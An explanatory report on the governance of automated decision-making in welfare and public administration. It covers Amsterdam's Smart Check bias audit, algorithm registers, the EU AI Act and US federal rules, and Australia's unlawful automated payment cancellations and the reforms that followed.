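No adjustment could have equalised all four measures. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labelled as worth investigating in the data, and when such rates differ, a model that makes mistakes will always look unequal on some measure. The rates were also doubtful, because they rested on staff judgements that the city admitted were subjective, and because the training data covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas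 caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

In 2022 the city tested the model on a year of recent applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

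The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past cases that had been worth investigating, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between foreign nationality and mistakes. Most of the gap disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change had widened a gap the city had not looked for, between parents and people without children.

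In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time the results affected the applicants. The model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at identifying applications with real mistakes. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

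The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious, which leads a model to overestimate how many cases are suspicious. The city could have corrected for this by raising the score at which it flagged people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the women and 108 of the men, a gap of 22%. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eleven.

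Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to test and refine the model, and the small numbers partly support his case. But more testing would have subjected people who needed the money to a model that had yet to outperform the staff. That was reason enough to stop. Stopping did not make the process fair, though, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had a more basic objection, which no bias test could have answered, that a city should not judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all.

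Outsiders know all this because the city let journalists check it. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* says Lighthouse Reports knew of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, which could have altered the numbers and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. They saw no sign of tampering, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports.

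### What governments disclose

Amsterdam also described Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the model as out of use. It was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the project, but it still includes the claim that the model can assess applications better than staff, and it omits the results of the pilot. Someone who read only the register would not learn why the project ended.

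Many governments now have some scheme of this kind, with different contents.

| Scheme | What a public body publishes |
|---|---|
| Australia's Information Publication Scheme | How it makes decisions that affect the public, with no standard form for automated ones |
| UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A tool's purpose, owner, data, risks and role in decisions, on a standard form |
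| The Netherlands' Algorithm Register | Similar details, with the legal basis and the names of any impact assessments |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a resulting level from I to IV |

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out with simple searches if they did so. According to its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies disclosed that they did, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

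The 19 agencies that did not disclose automated decisions were not necessarily hiding anything, because they may not have used their permission to automate. The reviewers did not ask them, though outside evidence suggested that at least two were automating decisions. The health department was one of the four agencies that did disclose automation, but the Ombudsman later criticised how little it had explained about its home care algorithm.

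Australian law gives people some protection when agencies don't disclose how they make decisions. An agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. From 10 December 2026, agencies must also include automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the Attorney-General’s Department notes. The Department of Education has asked the Commissioner to ensure that the extra work of further disclosure is appropriate and well targeted. That is a fair request, but if a benefits agency can't list its automated decisions without great effort, that is a more serious problem than the extra work.

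The UK's standard requires more detail. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. The number has grown since, but without a complete list of the tools in use, nobody outside government can work out what share the records cover.

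The Dutch registers have more entries, so their quality matters more. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a program that applies the welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Avola follows coded rules and does not use machine learning. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and campaign groups. Six of the eight started from the entry and mapped how the city controlled the program.

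The entry marked two impact assessments as done with a "yes" but did not say who had carried them out or what they had found. When the city gave the researchers the assessment of fundamental rights, they found no evidence of violations, but no error figures either. When asked how it measured errors, the city had said they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The documents also indicated that nobody tracked error metrics. Without counting errors, the city could not know that they were marginal.

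The entry emphasised that a caseworker makes the final decision, but it could not show how much time caseworkers have or whether they must justify departing from Avola's advice. Those conditions determine whether the oversight is real. The study's scenarios of what might go wrong are hypothetical, and its eight participants can't represent everyone who might use a register. But the error figures were in fact missing, and a member of the public would have had to make a formal information request to find that out.

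de Troya and colleagues suggest writing registers more for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who can use technical detail on other people's behalf. They also cite earlier research which found that registers improve an agency's own conduct, since officials who have to fill in an entry must first find out what systems they have.

Canada's scheme attaches the strongest consequences to disclosure. Before a federal department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must answer a questionnaire and publish the result. The answers produce a risk score. At level III (above 50% of the maximum score) and level IV (above 75%), a human must make the final decision, while at lower levels the system may decide alone.

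A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction lowers a score of 55%, which is level III, to about 47%, which is level II. The department can then remove the human from the final decision because it has described enough other safeguards. This may be sensible if those safeguards work, but the department fills in its own answers, so a high score shows only that it claims to have them.

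In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University counted about 300 AI tools across Canadian government. Federal departments had published fewer than 30 assessments at the time. The gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools do not involve decisions about individuals. The federal government has since published a broader register of more than 400 systems, which makes it easier to ask why a particular one has no assessment.

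### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these practices a legal duty. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant for certain sensitive purposes, including policing, migration, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it. A benefits agency that buys a model is usually a deployer, but one that builds its own, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

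Before it uses a high-risk system, a public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The assessment has to cover who will be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The authority must also:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
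- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- register its use in an EU database, which is public except for areas such as policing and migration;
- tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them, and explain an individual decision on request.

The fundamental rights assessment alone would not have prevented the gap in Avola's assessment, because an authority can describe possible harms at length without measuring how often the system is wrong. The provider's separate duties to test accuracy and document the results are the better remedy.

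Few of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them the month before. In European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attribute the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of national supervision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new timetable:

| Date | What applies |
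|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use |

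A city that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and does not significantly change the model's design can wait until August 2030 to comply. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine already covers any organisation that offers a chatbot under its own name, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so it applies to a council that offers one to residents.

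The 2026 changes also affect what auditors can do. Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing the ethnicity of the people it scored, which data protection law makes difficult. The new Article 4a, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers are not required to do this, so an agency can still choose not to check for bias. The same law weakened a duty to train staff. Agencies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of understanding.

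Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision, according to Legal 500. If the final version keeps this, an agency could not avoid the AI Act by having an official approve each output, though it might avoid the data protection rules on "solely" automated decisions that way.

A larger gap is that the Act covers only AI. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and Spain's electricity discount program both caused harm with rules simple enough for a clerk to apply, so the Act would probably not have covered either.

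### US rules for high-impact federal AI

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, consult its users and the people it affects, and offer people a way to appeal.

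Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

There is limited evidence that agencies comply with the rules. Each agency publishes a compliance plan and an annual inventory of its AI, but the plan only describes what the agency intends to do, and the agency itself decides which uses are high-impact. Because the word "principal" is open to interpretation, an agency might claim that its officials give more weight to other evidence than to a score. Only records of how often officials depart from the score would test this claim. Agencies compiled their 2024 inventories under similar rules, which the memorandum replaced. They identified more than 200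 uses that affected rights or safety, and obtained extra time to meet the requirements for most of them.

The memorandum also does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes, so it would not have applied to the formulas that cut home care in Idaho and Arkansas.

### Does disclosure earn public trust?

Governments often justify disclosure by saying it builds trust. The OAIC's report and the creators of the Dutch register both make this argument. The doubts about government AI in the OECD's survey show why they care about trust, but a survey of attitudes cannot show how disclosure would affect those doubts.

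UK research suggests that most people never see the disclosures. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare. It also found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation. The public may care more about having someone competent check these systems than about reading the disclosures themselves.

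Experiments give somewhat better evidence because researchers can control what people see. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a public administration researcher, found that Dutch participants considered an automated decision more trustworthy when it came with an explanation, and that making the algorithm accessible mattered less. This supports giving reasons to the person concerned, but it also means a fluent explanation could make a bad system seem trustworthy.

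People who depend on benefits may be harder to reassure. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. Amsterdam's Participation Council heard about Smart Check in detail at three meetings, but its opinion of the system did not improve.

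The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, because trusting an untrustworthy institution is a mistake that can seriously harm people. Trust is well placed when people give it to institutions that deserve it and withhold it from those that don't. To do this, they need evidence of an institution's competence, honesty and reliability that they can judge. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she warned that openness alone does not provide this evidence. An institution can release large amounts of information that nobody can assess, and publishing more does not stop it from deceiving people.

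The two aims can conflict. Suppose there are two benefits agencies, one reliable and one not, and 60% of the public trusts each. An honest audit of both raises trust in the reliable agency to 85% and lowers trust in the other to 15%. Average trust falls from 60% to 50%, so a minister who judged the audit by that measure would cancel the next one. But the share of correct judgements, counting both trust in the reliable agency and distrust of the unreliable one, rises from 50% to 85%.

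One objection is that low trust does harm even when an agency deserves more. People who expect unfair treatment may not claim money they are entitled to, or may ignore a flood warning. O'Neill can agree, since distrust of a reliable agency is also misplaced. Her argument rules out only methods of raising trust that would work equally well for an unreliable agency, such as an advertising campaign or a register entry that leaves out a failed pilot.

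Few applicants can judge evidence such as a table of error rates, so they have to rely on auditors and need a reason to trust them. Auditors can provide one by working in a way that others can check. For example, Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals it received from Amsterdam, so a sceptical statistician can redo the analysis, and a welfare adviser with no statistical training can ask a statistician what they found. The city's own register entry cannot be checked in this way because it gives a conclusion without any figures.

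## Stopping, correcting and reforming a failing system

An audit can show that a system is wrong, but the people it harmed still need their money back. Correcting a failing system involves five tasks:

1. noticing the fault;
2. stopping the system, or the part of it that is wrong;
3. finding everyone affected;
4. deciding their cases again and making good their losses;
5. changing the rule or institution that let the fault happen.

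Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how long it can take to stop, correct or reform a failing system. The framework penalises unemployed people who do not complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. It runs on a large automated system that applies fixed rules, without machine learning.

### A law that changed and software that did not

Private companies under contract to the government set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. Five demerits can put a person in the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment for four weeks and has to reapply. Most recipients get less than A$840 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation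 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

Until 2022 the law said officials "must" cut or cancel the payment of someone in the penalty zone who had no reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", which let officials decide not to cancel the payment of someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment without an excuse but turned up that afternoon.

The software had no step for this second decision. When an official recorded an unexcused failure, the software continued to cancel the payment automatically, and the officials did not consider the question either. By July 2024 the two agencies involved had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

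The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it planned no change to the software. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later DEWR repeated that it expected no changes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia had pursued the question further.

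### Why quality checks missed the fault

DEWR tested each new version of the software against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Those rules still reflected the old law, so software that followed them passed. Staff at Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they believed the automatic cancellations were lawful. More checks of either kind would not have found the problem.

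A test written from the new wording of the law could have exposed the fault. The tester would invent a person who had no excuse but whose payment an official might reasonably leave alone, such as the one who turned up in the afternoon, and check whether the software let the official do so. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising DEWR about something else.

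### From the first warning to the pause

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on the problem. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, roughly 350 came after the lawyers first raised the problem, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

DEWR had some reason to hesitate in September 2023, because Australian courts had not settled whether a computer may exercise a discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have acted then, but thought DEWR knew enough to act by the following March. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR shifted the risk of being wrong onto job seekers by carrying on.

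A mistaken pause in cancellations would have cost the government little. DEWR later repaid people an average of about A$1,450 each. If a cancellation typically saved the government that much, pausing for the whole ten months would have cost about A$500,000. But a person who wrongly lost four weeks' income might have been unable to pay the rent.

The pause was also incomplete. After it began, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related rule that DEWR did not pause until that September. DEWR made no public announcement at the time. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that they could lose their payments for a kind of failure that no longer led to cancellation. Temporary suspensions also continued, affecting hundreds of thousands of people each quarter, according to ACOSS.

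### Finding and repaying the people affected

DEWR first wrote to the 964 people in June 2025. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964. These figures come from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of two reports on the affair. Of the people affected, 46% were Indigenous, compared with 16% of those using the same employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

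DEWR compensated only people whose payments it thought an official would not have cancelled if the law had been followed. It argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish what each person had lost. This is a defensible reading, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the result unfair. An official who had never considered a person's circumstances in 2022 could hardly reconstruct them in 2025. People whom DEWR turned down, or who had also had to borrow money, had to find old records to prove a loss that the agencies had caused. The first letter didn't tell people when their payments had been unlawfully cancelled.

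Faults in the framework affected more people than the 964. Two earlier software errors had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long, and the repairs created a third error that affected 73 more. In March 2025 DEWR paused further penalties because of legal and operational failures that affected more than 10,000 people, according to ACOSS (2025). An analysis reported by the Guardian put the number of people with illegal cancellations above 300,000, a figure the Ombudsman cited but did not adopt. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte concluded that nobody could vouch for the decisions the system produced.

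DEWR says that in October 2026 it began using its own records to find people likely to be eligible and inviting them to claim for distress as well as lost money. They still have to make a claim, so people who no longer open official letters may miss out, as some of the British subpostmasters did.

### Stop rules and the authority to use them

A stop rule is a condition, written down before a system starts, under which a named person must suspend it. For example, an agency that accepts an error rate of 2% might have experienced staff decide 200 randomly chosen cases again each month, and suspend the system if it got ten or more of them wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, this rule will lead to a needless suspension in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate rises to 8%, the first monthly check will trigger a suspension about 96% of the time. A limit lower than ten would catch smaller problems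 but cause more needless suspensions.

Counting errors would not have exposed DEWR's fault if the staff who re-examined the cases had shared the same mistaken view of the law. An agency therefore also needs a rule for suspending a system over legal doubts. It could, for instance, suspend a system within a week of written advice that the system's decisions are probably unlawful, unless the head of the agency publishes reasons for continuing. Under that rule, DEWR would have had to suspend its system in March 2024 or publish its reasons for continuing.

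The person named in the rule needs the power to stop the system without anyone else's permission. DEWR's head, the secretary, had that power and eventually used it, but no rule set a deadline for using it. A secretary also answers to the minister whose policy a pause would interrupt. This is a reason to let an outside body order a temporary stop, although that body would know less about the consequences.

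### Staged rollout and restart

In a staged rollout, an agency tries a system on a small group, checks the results and expands only if they are good enough. This limits how many people a fault can harm before somebody finds it. The agency must use the same system in the later stages as it tested. HMRC changed its Child Benefit checks after the pilot, so the pilot's results were a poor guide to the expansion.

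Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is restarting its penalties in stages. In August 2026 its secretary, Simon Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused penalties would resume only once he was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law. The statement named who would decide but set no maximum error rate.

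Two powers returned on 26 October. One lets Services Australia cancel a person's payment if they don't get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks of being told to. The other allows suspensions for refusing work. The rule behind the 985 unlawful cancellations remains on hold, probably until early 2027, while DEWR arranges for people to take part in key decisions. Shepparton News reports that Duggan told a Senate committee the elements still on hold were more complex to return to lawful operation.

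The first stage can still affect many people, even though it makes legal sense to leave the decisions that need the most judgement until last. More than 80,000 payments were cancelled in a single year under the rules that have returned, according to The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. The advocacy organisations, which sit on DEWR's advisory group, said callers to its helpline routinely waited more than three hours, so people may struggle to report an error before it costs them money. According to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, DEWR pointed to software changes and better guidance and training. Those may be enough, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the test results. Restarting with a small random share of cases would have let DEWR measure its error rate before most people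 were at risk.

### A working fallback and the cost of stopping

An agency can stop a system safely only if it has another way to do the work. The US National Hurricane Center still consults physics-based models, so it could drop Google's model and keep issuing forecasts. The National Weather Service had no fallback when it stopped its AI translations in 2025. Keeping a fallback working costs money. Staff forget how to decide cases that a computer has handled for years, so an agency may need to have them keep deciding a share of cases by hand.

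Stopping a system can also do harm if the fallback is worse. Suppose a system decides 5,000 claims a month and gets 4% wrong, while the staff who would replace it would get 10% wrong. A three-month stop would cause 900 extra wrong decisions, and probably delays. Similarly, a forecaster who dropped the best hurricane model because it forecast one storm badly would have to rely on a worse model for the next.

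The kinds of error matter as well as their number. Let s and f be the error rates of the system and the fallback, and H and K the average harm that each one's errors do. Ignoring delay, stopping is better when

s × H > f × K

If the system's errors wrongly cut off someone's income and the fallback is to keep paying, the harm from each system error (H) may be 20 times the harm from each fallback error (K). If the system is wrong 4% of the time and the fallback 10%, the system then does eight times as much harm, even though it is right more often. DEWR was in roughly this situation, since people kept their payments while cancellations were paused. Defenders of the penalties could argue that a long pause might weaken the incentive to look for work, but that effect would have to be large to justify taking income away unlawfully.

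An agency cannot use the formula to justify an unlawful system, because it has no power to keep making decisions that the law forbids, however accurate they are. The agency can sometimes keep using the system for advice while officials make the decisions, which preserves some of the accuracy and avoids shutting the system down completely. This works only if the officials have the time and information to disagree with the advice.

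### What became of the Robodebt recommendations

The fifth task, changing the rules or institutions, usually falls to governments and parliaments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations in July 2023. It called for a new or expanded body to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It also called for a consistent legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review and explanations in plain language, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

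| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman | Adopted |
| Review routes and plain explanations | Uneven, with the aged care assessment tool a recent failure |
| A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | The government promised to consider one |
| A consistent legal framework | Consultation closed in January 2025, with no date for a draft |

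iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports the promise to consider a monitoring body. The state of New South Wales already had a similar but smaller-scale body, a committee set up in 2021 to review agencies' plans for custom-built AI before they use it.

In July 2026 the federal government made the legal framework one of five priorities for AI safety and put the Attorney-General in charge of it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework needs care because a single law would have to cover everything from a fee calculator to a disability assessment, and rules strict enough for the assessment would be a waste of effort for the calculator.

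Waiting for the framework has delayed other protections, however. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue digital protections for job seekers, covering fairness, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted them but, after the Royal Commission reported, held them back so that they would match the Attorney-General's framework. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the protections and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the protections.

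### The disability insurance law

While the framework was still in preparation, Parliament gave computers more power over one of the country's largest social programmes, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The amending law passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting, and took effect as an Act two days later, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026).

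The law lets computer programs make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The government mainly wanted to contain the scheme's cost, and the law's title refers to securing the scheme for future generations. If costs rise faster than taxpayers will accept, people with disabilities may lose far more than they would from an occasional wrong decision.

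UTS (2026), a university commentary, objected that the scheme had previously treated people as individuals, while the bill reduced the number of circumstances that count and let a computer weigh the rest instead of an experienced official. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said that automated decisions would also be harder to review. The law permits automation but does not require it, so much depends on which decisions the government chooses to automate. A program that approves a replacement wheelchair is less worrying than one that decides how many hours of care someone needs.

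The compliance framework's software did not do what the law required. The disability law removes one possible source of conflict between software and law by allowing a computer to exercise discretion. That would not have excused DEWR's software, which never weighed anyone's circumstances and so exercised no discretion.

### Proposals for stronger safeguards

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. It would require agencies to tell people when a computer had made a decision about them, explain the reasons and let a human overrule the result. Chaney had argued in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026) that the rules should be mandatory but demand less of low-risk systems, which partly addresses the concern about fee calculators.

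The Kyabram Free Press reported that the government was unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it was preparing its own. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General's Department said it was still consulting widely so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Bills from members outside the government rarely pass without its support, and the House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill in early November.

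On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, published *Computer Says No*, a report with eight recommendations. They include compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with powers to inspect and investigate, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The Royal Commission had recommended a very similar body more than three years earlier.

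### Why inquiries do or do not change practice

Kate Chaney MP wrote in *SAFEGUARDS ARE URGENTLY NEEDED TO PREVENT A ROBODEBT REPEAT* (April 2026) that "nothing has changed" since the Royal Commission. That is fair about the legal framework but too sweeping about how officials behave. Robodebt continued for about five years after the first legal advice against it, and ended only when a recipient went to court. DEWR stopped its cancellations without a court order, ten months after its lawyers raised a doubt, and later published the number of people affected. The Royal Commission had reported two months before the lawyers' warning, so its findings may have made officials more cautious. But the cancellations saved very little compared with what Robodebt was supposed to save, so stopping them was also much easier.

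Inquiries seem to have the most effect where an agency can carry out a recommendation with its own staff and without giving up power. DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, and it has since agreed with Services Australia on who does what when a law changes. A monitoring body, by contrast, needs money and perhaps legislation, and it could embarrass the government that created it. The Ombudsman can only recommend these measures.

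Deadlines may matter too. The disability law was meant to save money, and it went from debate in June to royal assent in August, while the safeguards had no comparable deadline. This is only one comparison, and a bill the government wants will move faster than one it does not. Still, an inquiry could recommend a temporary rule to apply until the permanent one is ready. The Ombudsman already advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretionary decision. If the government had made that advice binding in 2023, agencies would have had some protection while the Attorney-General's Department worked on the rest.
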